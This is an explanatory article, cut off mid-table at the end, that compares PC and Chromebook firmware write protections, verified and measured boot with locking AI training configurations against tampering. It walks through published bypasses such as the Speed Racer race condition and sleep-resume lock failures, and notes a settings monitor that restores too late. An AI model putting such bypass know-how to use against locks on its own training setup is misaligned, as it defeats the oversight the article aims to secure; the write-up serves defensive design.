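# Locking AI training configurations the way computers lock boot code

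## Why is boot code kept apart, and what would be its counterpart in AI training?

Boot code is the first instructions a processor runs after power-on. It prepares the hardware, then loads and starts everything else, including the operating system. Computer makers store it in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without electricity, and protect it so that software running later cannot easily change it. Boot code is one kind of firmware, the general name for software stored in a device's own non-volatile memory.

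Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model does well on example data. Before the run starts, they choose the data, code and settings, which together are called the training configuration. Some of these choices are meant to make the model behave safely. Anyone who can change them unnoticed can change the model. Developers could in principle lock the configuration much as computer makers lock boot code. How much that would protect the model depends on how boot protection works and how closely a training run resembles a computer starting up.

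### One memory for instructions and data

Some early electronic computers did not need boot code. Operators set up ENIAC, an American machine of the 1940s, by connecting cables for each new problem, so the program was already in place when the power came on. The need for boot code arose with the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same rewritable memory as its data. Practically every computer since has used this design.

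*Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, written by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann for the US Army in 1946, describes a computer that keeps numbers and instructions in the same memory. They reasoned that a general-purpose machine has to store both, and that one memory can hold both if the instructions, which they called "orders", are also written as numbers. The planned memory had 4,096 positions of 40 binary digits each, and an order that referred to the memory carried a twelve-digit binary address, just enough to identify any position. In a machine of this type, a stored word has no fixed status. It acts as an instruction when the control unit fetches it as one, and as a number when the arithmetic unit fetches it.

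Burks and colleagues wanted programs to rewrite instructions. Their example is interpolation, which means estimating a value that falls between entries in a table. The location of the relevant entries depends on a number the program has just calculated, so the program works out the location and writes it into the address part of a later instruction. When that instruction runs, it fetches the right entries. Burks and colleagues called this a partial substitution because only the address changes, while a total substitution replaces the whole word. They wrote that the importance of partial substitutions "can hardly be overestimated". A programmer could write a routine once in general form, keep it in a library and let the machine fill in the addresses for each new problem.

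The drawback is that a faulty program can overwrite its neighbours or itself, and a hostile one can replace their instructions. Later designs added restrictions, such as modern operating systems marking the memory that holds running code as read-only. But those marks are also stored in memory, and software that gains the operating system's privileges can change them.

A computer also needs a way to load its first program. Burks and colleagues noted that at the start of a problem "the computer is empty", and an empty memory contains no instruction to load anything. They therefore built the loading step into the circuits of the control unit. When the operator presses a switch, the machine reads numbers one at a time from a magnetic wire and places them in consecutive memory positions while a counter keeps track. After the specified quantity has arrived, a detection circuit stops the reading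 and the control unit goes to the instruction in the first position. Because the loader is wired into the machine, no program can overwrite it.

Later machines gave the loader a small memory of its own. EDSAC, a British computer of the late 1940s, had a fixed program, completed by David Wheeler in 1948, stored on stepping switches. Pressing the start button copied that program into the main memory, where it read further instructions from punched tape. In 1971 Digital Equipment Corporation began to offer a circuit card for its PDP-11 minicomputer with 512 diodes, one for each bit, so the whole start-up program had to fit into 64 bytes. Cutting a diode off wrote a zero.

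Boot code has to survive both the loss of power and the programs it starts. Today's working memory, random-access memory (RAM), loses its contents when the power goes off, so boot code has to be stored in another kind of memory. Many minicomputers of the 1960s had magnetic-core memory, which keeps its contents without power, so an operator could enter a short loader by hand through the front-panel switches and expect to find it there the next day. But occasionally a faulty program went into a loop that overwrote all of memory, including the loader, and somebody had to enter it again.

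### From reset to the operating system

No software is running to tell a processor where to find its first instruction, so its designers fix the address. According to Intel's manual for its PC processors, the first instruction after a hardware reset comes from physical address FFFFFFF0 in hexadecimal, 16 bytes below the top of the address range. The chip that holds the start-up code has to occupy that address. Sixteen bytes hold only a few instructions, so they usually contain a jump to the rest of the start-up program.

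On a PC, that program is traditionally the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), which newer machines replace with its successor, UEFI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2011) describes the BIOS as the first program that runs on the main processor. It initialises and tests hardware such as the keyboard and screen, and it loads the operating system. Getting the RAM to work is one of its more complicated jobs, because until then the start-up code has almost nowhere to store intermediate results.

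The BIOS then checks a list of storage devices until it finds one that can start the machine. In the older scheme, it copies the first 512 bytes of that disk into RAM and runs them. Only 446 of those bytes can hold code, because a table of the disk's partitions takes up most of the rest, so this program mainly loads a larger one. The larger loader can read files and may offer the user a choice of operating systems. It copies the kernel, the core of the operating system, into RAM and starts it. UEFI skips the 512-byte step and reads the loader as a file from a reserved part of the disk.

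Other devices boot in much the same stages as PCs. Intel's *Arria V Hard Processor System Technical Reference Manual* (2022) describes a chip that combines processor cores with programmable logic. The chip's boot ROM, the read-only memory for boot code, holds 64 kilobytes at a fixed range of addresses. The code there determines where to load from, sets up the processor after a reset, copies a preloader from flash memory into RAM if necessary, and jumps to it.

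The classic account no longer fits every PC. In AMD's Zen chips, according to the documentation of the open-source firmware project coreboot, a separate security processor starts first. It runs code from an unchangeable ROM on the chip, then finds further firmware in the flash chip, verifies it and runs it. That firmware sets up the RAM and unpacks the BIOS into it. The security processor then releases the main processor from reset, so the main processor takes its first instruction from RAM that other code has already filled. Start-up still begins with a small program in memory that no software can write to, but a different processor runs it.

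### From mask ROM to flash

The most literal way to fix boot code is to store it in mask ROM, whose contents the manufacturer builds into the chip's structure, so no electrical signal can change them afterwards. In one common type, the chip has a grid of lines with transistors at the crossings, and a photographic mask determines during fabrication which transistors connect. A connected transistor can stand for 1 and an unconnected one for 0.

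This permanence was expensive. Every revision of the program needed a new mask, which only paid off in large quantities, and fixing a fault found after sale meant recalling the product and replacing the chip. Other kinds of memory gradually relaxed the restriction. Programmable ROM can be written once, after manufacture. The erasable version that Dov Frohman invented at Intel in 1971 can be erased with strong ultraviolet light and programmed again. Electrically erasable memory followed a year later, and in the early 1980s Fujio Masuoka at Toshiba invented flash, a form of it that can quickly erase and rewrite one part of a chip thousands of times. By 2000 cheap rewritable chips had almost eliminated the market for mask ROM, although processors still contain small permanent ROMs that hold the first stage of start-up.

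With flash memory, a manufacturer can correct the boot code on machines that customers already own by sending them a file. But the hardware no longer guarantees that software can't change the code. Any program that can reach the chip's write commands can in principle rewrite the boot code, unless something blocks it. The consequences were serious enough that NIST issued guidelines on preventing unauthorised changes to BIOS firmware in PC flash memory. Computer makers now have to add protections themselves, for instance registers that disable writing to part of the chip.

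### Hashes and signatures

A designer can also let code change and have the machine check it before use, using hashes and signatures, two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and in practice any change to the file gives a different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can therefore check whether a file has changed. A signature removes the need to distribute a new hash for every file. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file, though not that the file is good.

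The public key must then be protected, because an attacker who can replace it can approve anything. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes one way to protect it. The manufacturer puts the boot ROM, which contains Apple's public key, into the chip at fabrication. The ROM's code checks that Apple has signed the next program, a loader called iBoot, before allowing it to load. After finishing its own tasks, iBoot verifies the kernel and runs it. Older models have another loader between the ROM and iBoot, which goes through the same check. Engineers call this verified boot. Nothing earlier checks the ROM itself, so the rest of the chain relies on the ROM being correct, which is why Apple calls it the hardware root of trust.

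All these machines have a small fixed base under a large changeable state. On a PC, the base is the firmware in a flash chip on the motherboard, and the state is the operating system and files on the drive, which take up far more space and change every day. The owner can wipe the drive and install a different operating system, and the same firmware will load it. A restart also returns the processor to the same first instruction, whatever went wrong in the previous session. But an intact base does not guarantee that the state is safe. Firmware that doesn't check signatures will load an infected operating system, and even a properly signed operating system may still run a harmful program.

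### How a training run produces a model

A current AI model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them or more. Programmers write the calculation, and the training run sets the parameters.

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the procedure. Suppose that the model multiplies its input by a number w, that w starts at 1, and that the training data consist of one example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. The run also needs an objective, a formula that turns the model's performance into one number for the training to improve. Here it is the square of the error, and lower is better. At first the model outputs 2, so the error is −4 and the objective stands at 16. The slope of the objective with respect to w is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, which means that raising w will bring the objective down.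 The training program moves w a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05 the new value is

w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The next step brings w to 2.28 and the one after that to about 2.57. Further steps move it towards 3, where the error is zero.

A large run does this for billions of parameters at once, with a fresh batch of examples at each step. For a language model, most of the examples are ordinary text, and the objective measures how well the model predicts the next fragment of text. In later stages, developers use chosen examples, or scores for the model's answers, to favour useful and safe behaviour. The parameters usually start as random numbers, so nearly everything the finished model can do, and any tendency it has to behave safely, must come from training.

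A run may last weeks or months, and the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at that moment. In the small example, the checkpoint after the second step would be a file containing the number 2.28. Engineers resume from a checkpoint when hardware fails, and the model a company releases is also a checkpoint.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning the small model on an example in which 2 should give 8 moves w from 3 towards 4. An adapter can achieve the same result without changing w. It adds a number a, so that the model multiplies its input by w + a, and training changes only a. With w fixed at 3, a moves from 0 towards 1, and the model gives the same answers as it would after ordinary fine-tuning. This saves a lot of work in a large model. A square table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has almost 17 million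 entries, and a common type of adapter can adjust it using two narrow tables with a total of 65,536 entries.

Training always takes a configuration and data and produces parameters. In the small example, the configuration consists of the multiplication rule, the starting value, the squared error, the step size and the number of steps. A real configuration is much longer. If we change the target in the single data point from 6 to 10, the same code produces a w of 5. We can't tell from w alone which data produced it, since training on an example in which 1 should give 3 also leads to a w of 3. After training, the model uses only w and the multiplication rule to compute its answers, and no longer needs the data, the objective or the step size.

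### The proposed correspondence

The two facts that made boot code necessary have rough equivalents in AI training. The files that define a training run may be on storage that programs in the run can write to, and a program with that access can change the settings for the next run, much as a program in the 1946 design can rewrite instructions. The model's parameters start out random, which resembles a memory with nothing useful in it, because whatever the model becomes has to come from outside them. This suggests treating the training configuration as the counterpart of boot code and the parameters as the counterpart of the operating system and files.

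Comparisons between computers and AI systems do not all agree. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) liken a language model to a processor. They treat the text it can take in at one time, along with any external memory, as virtual memory, and the software that gives it tools and schedules its tasks as the operating system. Some of the work they survey instead likens the model to the operating system's kernel. Lin and colleagues' core table has no row for boot code, which is understandable because the table describes models in use, and a training configuration takes effect before then. They also warn that "'Resembles' does not imply 'is'", and that a purely rhetorical analogy gives no testable predictions.

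Boot code runs at every restart, but a training configuration is used once and the finished model runs without it. Somebody who later fine-tunes the model can change its parameters without touching the original configuration, which weakens the analogy. On the other hand, boot code only loads an operating system that programmers have already written, whereas training under the configuration creates the model's parameters. A lock on the configuration might therefore affect the result more than a lock on boot code affects an operating system. The correspondence is a hypothesis, and each half of it depends on a condition that experiments and engineering practice can check.

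| In a computer | Proposed counterpart in AI training | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Training configuration | Developers can identify everything that belongs to it and stop later software from changing it |
| Operating system and files | Parameters | Fixing the configuration limits what the parameters can become, and later changes do not undo the safe behaviour |

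## How does a computer stop software from overwriting its boot code?

Unlike mask ROM, flash needs a lock, and on a PC most of the locking happens outside the flash chip. Programs can reach the chip only through the SPI controller, a circuit in the chipset (the support electronics around the main processor). The controller has registers, small storage cells whose bits determine which commands it passes on to the chip. To protect the boot code, the start-up firmware must set these registers correctly before any other software runs.

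### Why PC makers leave the flash writable

PC makers don't permanently block writes to the firmware chip when a machine leaves the factory, because they want to update machines already in use and because the firmware keeps its own settings on the same chip. According to Eclypsium, a firmware security company, owners used to update the BIOS by starting the computer from a floppy disk. As hardware and firmware grew more complex, makers wanted a way to update it while the operating system was running. The settings include UEFI variables, which are named values that the firmware keeps from one start to the next. Eclypsium's *Protecting System Firmware Storage* (2019) points out that any machine that allows firmware updates or changes to these variables at runtime must have some way to enable writes.

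The protections therefore have to allow some writes and refuse others, and on a PC much of that decision is made by code running in system management mode (SMM). This is the most privileged mode of ordinary PC processors. A signal called the system management interrupt suspends everything else, including the operating system, and starts a routine that the firmware placed in a reserved part of RAM during start-up. Many manufacturers' update programs leave the new data in memory for a routine in SMM to write to the flash, according to *Miscellaneous Intel info*, part of the documentation for flashrom, an open-source tool for reading and writing flash chips.

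### The flash descriptor

The flash chip is divided into regions, which on current Intel processors include the BIOS, the firmware of a separate management processor called the Management Engine, and the firmware of the network adapter. The first region, the flash descriptor, contains a map of the others and a table of permissions. Intel's *SPI0 for Flash* describes a section of the descriptor that sets read and write access to each region separately for each device that uses the chip, including the main processor, the Management Engine and the network adapter.

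Kovah and Kallenberg decode one such entry in *Advanced x86*, a course on PC firmware. On their example machine, the main processor's permissions are the hexadecimal number 1A1B0000. The first two digits hold the write permissions and the next two the read permissions, with one bit per region. In binary, 1A is 00011010. Counting from zero at the right, the ones are in positions 1, 3 and 4, so the main processor may write to those three regions, which hold the BIOS, the network adapter's firmware and platform data. The read value, 1B, has an additional one in position 0, which stands for the descriptor, so the processor can read the descriptor but can't change it. It can neither read nor write the Management Engine's firmware.

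On a machine that Eclypsium examined, the same entry was FFFF0000. Every permission bit was 1, so the main processor could rewrite everything, including the descriptor. Malicious software on such a machine could corrupt the map or grant itself whatever access it lacked. Intel instructs manufacturers to make the descriptor read-only before a machine leaves the factory, and Kovah and Kallenberg report that manufacturers rarely forget. Dasharo, an open-source firmware distribution, typically keeps the descriptor writable because some of its features need to modify it.

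Smaller omissions are more common. Eclypsium found that manufacturers often left the network adapter's region writable, even on machines with Intel's twelfth-generation processors. Two Eclypsium researchers have shown how to hide code or data there.

Even a correctly locked descriptor can't protect the boot code by itself, because it sets permissions for whole components, such as the main processor or the network adapter, and not for individual programs. The firmware has to save its settings in the BIOS region, so the descriptor normally lets the main processor write there. It therefore doesn't stop a malicious program running on that processor with enough privileges from writing there too.

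### The write-enable bit and its lock

Three bits in another register, BIOS Control, help protect the boot code from being overwritten. The first is BIOS write enable (BIOSWE). The controller allows only reads of the BIOS region when this bit is 0, and also allows writes when it is 1. On its own, the bit prevents little more than accidental writes, since any software with the operating system's full privileges can set it to 1.

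The second bit, BLE or BIOS lock enable, makes the controller raise a system management interrupt whenever software changes BIOSWE from 0 to 1. The routine in SMM then checks whether the request is legitimate and sets BIOSWE back to 0 if it isn't. Once software turns BLE on, only a platform reset, such as a restart, can clear it.

BIOS Lock Enable (BLE) is a weaker lock than its name suggests. Kallenberg, Butterworth and colleagues stress in *Defeating Signed BIOS Enforcement* that the register does not itself protect the flash. It lets the computer maker run a routine that can turn writing back off when software turns it on. If that routine fails to reset the write-enable bit, the BIOS stays writable even though the lock is on.

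When the third bit, SMM_BWP, is 1, the controller refuses writes to the BIOS region unless all processors are in SMM, even if BIOSWE is 1.

Newer Intel documentation calls the three bits WPD, LE and EISS. In Intel's register description for its Core Ultra processors, EISS starts at 1 after a reset and LE starts at 0. The mode rule is therefore on by default, but only LE prevents software from changing it. If the firmware never sets LE, a malicious program can clear EISS and then set WPD to open the BIOS for writing.

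### The Speed Racer race condition

Many machines had BLE on and SMM_BWP off, and relied on the routine in SMM to reverse any unauthorised change. Corey Kallenberg and Rafal Wojtczuk showed that the routine could run too late. CERT Coordination Center's *Intel BIOS locking mechanism contains race condition that enables write protection bypass* (2015) is the public notice of the flaw, which its discoverers named Speed Racer. John Butterworth and Sam Cornwell of the research organisation MITRE had found it independently.

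The flaw is that setting BIOSWE to 1 makes the flash writable before the chipset checks BLE and raises the interrupt. The flash stays writable until the routine in SMM sets the bit back to 0 a little later. One thread of a malicious program can keep setting BIOSWE while another, on a different processor core, keeps sending write commands. Most of those commands fail, but occasionally one arrives while the flash is writable and succeeds. The attacker repeats this until all of the new code is in place.

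SMM_BWP blocks the second thread's write even if the routine is slow. That thread is running outside SMM, so the controller refuses the write whatever the value of BIOSWE. *Race Condition*, from TianoCore, the project that develops the main open-source UEFI code, tells reviewers to check that no thread remains outside SMM's protected memory while the flash is unlocked.

BLE allows write access and then tries to revoke it, whereas SMM_BWP checks permission before each write. The difference matters for any lock, including one on AI training settings. Suppose a program can edit a settings file, and a monitor restores the original a second later. A training run that reads the file within that second will keep using the altered settings even after the file is restored.

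Intel attributed Speed Racer to misconfiguration by BIOS developers, not to a fault in its chips, and said it had given them guidance on protection through SMM for many years. The correct setting existed, but the two older bits together looked like a complete lock, and experienced firmware developers treated them as one. CERT Coordination Center listed the BIOS suppliers American Megatrends and Phoenix as affected, along with Lenovo. Apple, Dell, IBM and the firmware supplier Insyde were not. A supplier's correction had to pass through each computer maker before it reached customers, and the mistake persisted after Speed Racer was publicized. Vulners' *CVE-2018-9069* records the same kind of unprotected race in some Lenovo IdeaPad notebooks, which might let an attacker with administrator access alter the BIOS.

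### Protected ranges and the lockdown bit

Even with all three bits set correctly, code in SMM can write anywhere in the BIOS region, so an exploitable error in that code might let an attacker rewrite the BIOS. There is a lot of this code. Kallenberg and colleagues counted 495 firmware modules in a Dell Latitude E6430, of which 144 had "smm" in their names and presumably ran at least partly in that mode.

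Kallenberg and colleagues demonstrated the danger on an older machine, a Dell Latitude D630, with an attack that other researchers had published in 2009. A program fills the processor's cache, its small fast memory, with false copies of the SMM code and then triggers an interrupt, which makes the processor run them. The original attack gave access to SMM only until the next reset. Kallenberg and colleagues used it to keep Dell's routine from resetting BIOSWE, which let them write to the BIOS. Because the BIOS installs the SMM code at every start, controlling the BIOS made their access to SMM permanent.

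The protected range registers remove this dependence on SMM. Each of the five registers, PR0 to PR4, can hold the first and last addresses of a range and bits that block reads or writes within it. The controller enforces these restrictions against all software on the main processor, including SMM code. Dasharo's *Firmware Update Dependencies* notes that the protected addresses stay locked regardless of BIOSWE.

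A rule that applies to SMM also applies to the firmware's own legitimate writes. If a protected range covers the whole BIOS region, the firmware can no longer save settings there, so a maker who wants to protect the code and still save settings has to leave the settings area out of the range. An update to the protected code has to happen after a restart, before the firmware sets the ranges again.

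The flash lockdown bit, FLOCKDN, stops ordinary software from clearing the range registers and then writing to the chip. Once the firmware sets it to 1, software can't change the ranges or FLOCKDN itself until the next platform reset. Kallenberg and colleagues consider FLOCKDN and correctly configured ranges sufficient to protect the chip against writes, and more robust than the BIOS Control bits.

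Setting the lockdown bit freezes the current write-protection settings, even if protection is off. In *SPI controller and Lock bits*, a message to the coreboot mailing list, a developer describes trying to let owners update the flash after proving their identity with a hardware key, and to make it read-only just before the operating system starts. The plan failed because coreboot had already set the lockdown bit, FLOCKDN, so the developer could no longer turn on write protection.

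### One machine, before and after

Eclypsium published readouts it made with CHIPSEC, an open-source tool for testing firmware protections. On one machine, the BIOS region ran from hexadecimal address 300000 to FFFFFF, which is 13 megabytes. The BIOS Control register contained hexadecimal 888, whose last eight bits are 10001000 in binary. BIOSWE (bit 0, counting from the right), BLE (bit 1) and SMM_BWP (bit 5) were all 0. The bits set to 1 control unrelated functions, such as how the controller reads ahead. All five protected range registers were empty.

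Suppose a malicious program with the operating system's full privileges tries to change this machine's boot code, and the descriptor lets the main processor write to the BIOS region, as it usually does. The program's first write fails because BIOSWE is 0. The program then sets BIOSWE to 1, which changes the register's value to 889. Because BLE is 0, this triggers no interrupt and the bit stays at 1. The program tries the write again, and it succeeds because SMM_BWP is 0 and no protected range covers the address. A write to any other address in the 13 megabytes would also succeed.

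To correct the settings, the firmware has to turn on BLE and SMM_BWP and leave BIOSWE off, which changes the register from 888 to 8AA and makes its last eight bits 10101010. *W836xx : HP Z820 : flashrom -V* (Tauner, 2014) is a reply to a user who could not write to the flash of an HP workstation. That machine's register contained 2A, or 00101010 in binary, which has the same settings for all three bits.

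On the corrected machine, the program's first write fails as before. When the program sets BIOSWE to 1, the interrupt stops it and the routine in SMM sets the bit back to 0. Trying to write before the routine resets the bit also fails, because the controller refuses writes from outside SMM. Tauner advised the HP user to use an external programmer, a device that connects directly to the flash chip. These settings can't stop someone who does that, because the commands no longer go through the controller.

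Code in SMM can still overwrite the boot code. The firmware can prevent this by placing its boot code in a protected range and then setting FLOCKDN. The table shows the result of each attempt to overwrite the boot code under four configurations, assuming the SMM routine works properly.

| Settings | Program sets BIOSWE, then writes | Program races the SMM routine | Code in SMM writes |
|---|---|---|---|
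| BLE 0, SMM_BWP 0, no ranges | Succeeds | No race needed | Succeeds |
| BLE 1, SMM_BWP 0, no ranges | Usually fails | Succeeds after enough attempts | Succeeds |
| BLE 1, SMM_BWP 1, no ranges | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| BLE 1, SMM_BWP 1, boot code in a protected range, FLOCKDN 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Locks that makers set wrongly

Every protection in the table is a setting that somebody has to choose. Intel supplies the registers, but the computer maker's firmware sets them, often using code from another company. Kallenberg and colleagues used a tool called Copernicus to survey the computers at MITRE, their employer. Of 5,197 machines that were supposed to accept only signed BIOS updates, 4,779, or 92 per cent, relied entirely on the BIOS Control register and had no protected ranges. The figure probably overstates the problem across the industry, because a large share of the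 sample were Dell machines, which never seemed to use the ranges, but some other makers' machines also lacked them.

Requiring signed updates doesn't help much if the flash chip isn't properly write-protected. Kallenberg and colleagues cite an ASUS computer whose official update program accepted only signed firmware, but whose flash protections were misconfigured, so an attacker could skip the program and write to the chip directly.

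The locks also clear at every reset, and the firmware has to set them again. *CERT Coordination Center's BIOS implementations fail to properly set UEFI write protections after waking from sleep mode (2015)* describes certain Dell computers that set BLE properly during a normal start but not after sleep. The chipset treats waking from sleep as a reset, so BLE returns to 0. An attacker with sufficient privileges could put the machine to sleep, wake it, and then replace the BIOS with any code. Apple had a similar fault with FLOCKDN. Dell's list of corrected products has two dozen entries. The researchers first notified Dell in August 2013, almost two years before the notice appeared.

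An update can also introduce this kind of mistake. The Eclypsium article reports firmware updates that fixed bugs but undid important security settings, so it is worth reading the registers back regularly even if the firmware once set them correctly. CHIPSEC automates this test. Its *bios_wp module* fails a machine if SMM-based protection is not correctly configured and the protected ranges don't cover the entire BIOS region. Linux has made part of the check easier since version 6.13 by providing files that show whether the flash controller is write-protected and which of its locks are on (kernel documentation hosted by AlmaLinux, 2025).

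### A physical signal in ChromeOS

Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, also keep their firmware in flash, but their makers protect it with a barrier that ordinary software can't reach. The flash chip has registers that mark part of its contents as read-only, and a write-protect pin. *Firmware / EC write protection*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind ChromeOS, explains that software normally can't change those registers while the signal on the pin is active.

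ChromeOS divides firmware into a read-only section and a rewritable one. Chromium's *Firmware Write Protection* describes this division in two of the smaller controllers inside a Chromebook. Both start in their read-only section, which the factory locks and nobody updates afterwards. In the fingerprint controller, the read-only section contains a public key and checks the rewritable section's signature before jumping to it. For the embedded controller, which handles basic hardware functions, the main processor checks a hash of the rewritable section and supplies a good copy if the check fails. Updates change only the rewritable section, so the makers can fix most faults without unlocking the read-only one.

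On these controllers, software can turn write protection on at any time but can't turn it off while the hardware signal is active. The setting is stored in non-volatile memory, so it survives a restart, and the firmware doesn't have to restore it after the computer wakes from sleep.

Software can exploit every weakness in the PC protections described above. A malicious program can set BIOSWE, exploit a race between two threads or look for errors in SMM code, and it can do so over the internet on thousands of machines. But on Chromebooks from about 2012 to 2016, a screw, switch or jumper inside the case kept the signal active, so someone had to open each machine by hand to remove the protection. The drawback is that no software update can repair a fault in the read-only section, which gives makers a strong reason to keep it small.

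The owner of such a machine can still unlock it. Chromium's instructions for the older models are to open the case, remove the screw or flip the switch, start the computer in developer mode and run a command that clears the protection registers. The firmware stays writable even if the owner then puts the screw back, because the screw only protects the registers' contents, which now allow writing. Somebody who later opened the case and saw the screw could easily conclude that the machine was protected.

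Starting in 2017, Google moved control of the write-protect signal to a security chip called Cr50. According to *Firmware Write Protection on ChromeOS Devices*, MrChromebox.tech's guide for people who install their own firmware, the chip on most early boards of this type keeps the signal active while the battery is connected. An owner can turn the signal off by opening the case and unplugging the battery, or by sending the chip a command through a special debugging cable with the case closed.

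Most Chromebook families introduced since 2023 have a different chip, Ti50, and unplugging the battery no longer turns off write protection. At every start, Ti50 also checks the read-only firmware and the protection registers, including whether protection is on and which addresses it covers. If either check fails, Ti50 holds the main processor in reset and the computer doesn't start, even in recovery mode. A machine with cleared registers therefore can't pass as protected, as an older one could once its screw was put back.

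Owners who want to install their own firmware must first tell Ti50 to accept unverified read-only code and then turn off the hardware protection. They can do both with a program inside ChromeOS, without a screwdriver or a cable. The barrier is now largely the security chip's rules for accepting those commands, so the protection depends on the chip's firmware being correct.

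## How can locked boot code be updated or repaired?

Boot code contains mistakes, and if nobody can unlock it, they can't be fixed. Chromebook makers accept this for the read-only section of their firmware, which no software update can repair. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) describes the same trade-off for read-only memory in general, which gives strong protection but prevents the maker from fixing bugs. That document is the draft of NIST's SP 800-193, which extends the institute's earlier BIOS advice to all the firmware in a computer and was published in final form as Regenscheid (2018).

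Most manufacturers therefore allow changes and make the machine check them. The draft distinguishes authentication from authorisation. An update is authentic if the manufacturer produced exactly this file, which a signature can show. It is authorised if the owner agrees to install it, which takes a password, an administrator's command or a person at the machine. The update code has to verify the signature before it completes the update, for example while the new firmware is still in RAM. If the power fails halfway through a write, the machine must still be able to update or recover at the next start.

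The draft lets someone install firmware without the signature only if they are physically present, for instance to rescue a machine whose normal update program no longer works. A remote console does not count as presence, and neither does any signal that malicious software could imitate. However, a dishonest technician with access to the machine can also install firmware this way.

### Verified boot, stage by stage

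Checking an update protects only against changes made through the update program. Verified boot repeats the check every time the computer starts, so it also catches changes made in other ways.

When a device with a boot ROM, a loader and a kernel resets, the processor runs the code in the ROM, which copies the loader from flash into RAM. The ROM code hashes that copy and uses its public key to check whether the loader's signature matches the hash. If it does, the processor jumps to the loader; otherwise, the ROM code halts the boot or starts a recovery procedure. Once running, the loader checks the kernel the same way, using its own public key. An attacker can't swap that second key because it is part of the loader, and the ROM code has just checked the whole loader.

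The ROM code has to check the copy in RAM that the processor is about to run. If it checked the file in flash and then copied it, somebody could change the file in between.

On a PC, two mechanisms divide this work. Intel Boot Guard checks the firmware in the flash chip against a key whose hash the manufacturer has burned into the hardware. UEFI Secure Boot, which is part of that firmware, then checks programs that come from elsewhere, such as the operating system's loader. It relies on a hierarchy of keys that Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* sets out:

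- The Platform Key, which usually belongs to the computer maker, authorises the Key Enrollment Keys.
- Whoever holds a Key Enrollment Key can change two lists in the firmware, called DB and DBX.
- DB identifies the code that the firmware accepts, mostly through certificates, which are files that bind a public key to its owner and to an expiry date.
- DBX identifies code that the firmware must refuse even if DB would accept it.

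### Measured boot

Verified boot either continues or stops, and leaves no evidence for anyone outside the machine. Measured boot lets every stage run but records what it was. On PCs the record goes into the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor with its own small memory. The TPM's measurement registers start from a known value at reset, typically all zeros. Software has no command for writing a chosen value into them. It can only submit the hash of a component, and the TPM then calculates

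new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. With SHA-256, the TPM joins two 256-bit values and hashes the resulting 512 bits to 256 bits.

Suppose that a machine starts in three stages: firmware F, loader L and kernel K. A fixed piece of code measures F before running it, F measures L, and L measures K. The register goes through these values:

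R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(F))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(L))

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(K))

If an attacker replaces the loader with a malicious one, L′, the firmware measures L′ before running it, so the register contains R₂′ = H(R₁ ‖ H(L′)). L′ then controls the machine, and the attacker wants the register to end at R₃, as it does after a clean start.

L′ can't set the register back to R₁. If it submits the hash of the genuine loader, the result is H(R₂′ ‖ H(L)), which only extends a record that already includes L′. If it submits the hash of the genuine kernel, the result is H(R₂′ ‖ H(K)), which differs from R₃ because R₂′ differs from R₂. To reach R₃, it would have to find an x such that H(R₂′ ‖ x) equals R₃. Nobody knows a practical shortcut for doing this with SHA-256, and guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A reset clears the register, but then the firmware runs first and measures L′ again.

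The final value can't be turned back into a list of components, so the software also keeps an event log in ordinary memory. L′ can edit the log, but anyone who has the log can repeat the calculation. If the log lists the genuine loader, the result is R₃, which doesn't match the value in the register.

All of this depends on the first measurement. If an attacker can replace the code that measures F, the replacement can submit the hash of the original firmware, and the record will look correct. The measuring code is a root of trust and needs the same kind of protection as the boot ROM.

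### Attestation

Attestation makes the register useful to other people. A verifier, such as a company's network server, sends the machine a random number. The TPM signs that number together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the TPM, and the machine returns the signed statement with the event log. The random number prevents the machine from reusing a statement it saved before an attack.

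The verifier also needs reference values to compare the evidence with. In the scheme that TianoCore describes, the manufacturer supplies these in a manifest. Measurements of code, settings and security policy go into different registers, so the comparison can show which of them differs. If only the settings differ, somebody has changed the configuration, and the verifier can decide whether that matters.

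Measurement alone does not stop L′ from running. The protection comes from what the verifier does next, such as refusing a network connection or withholding a decryption key. A match is also evidence only of which code ran, so if the reference firmware has a flaw, every machine running that firmware still passes.

### Rollback protection

A firmware signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the code. If version 5 of a device's firmware has a serious error that version 6 corrects, an attacker who reinstalls version 5 will still pass the signature check, because the manufacturer signed that version too.

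Devices usually block older signed versions by storing a minimum version number that ordinary software can't lower. If the minimum is 6, the device refuses version 5 even though its signature is valid. Samsung Knox's *NIST requirements* describes similar checks in Samsung's update process. Windows has a newer form of this check. According to a reply on a Microsoft forum, Microsoft can add an entry to DBX that looks like a hash but encodes the lowest acceptable version of a component, and recent boot loaders refuse to load anything older. One entry can therefore replace a long list of individual files.

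Rollback protection makes repair harder. If version 6 crashes on some machines, their owners want to go back to version 5. The draft of SP 800-193 allows a return to an earlier version under suitable controls, which might include requiring a person to be at the machine. It also makes sense to raise the minimum permitted version only after the new version has started successfully. Otherwise, a bad update can leave a device with no permitted firmware that works.

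### Protection, detection and recovery

SP 800-193 sets requirements for protection (preventing unauthorised changes), detection (noticing those that happen anyway) and recovery (restoring a sound state). All three apply to code and to what the guidelines call critical data. These are settings that persist without power and must be valid for the device to start and stay secure, such as the Secure Boot settings and the order in which a PC tries its storage devices. The table summarises the main requirements in Regenscheid's draft.

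| Duty | Code | Critical data |
|---|---|---|
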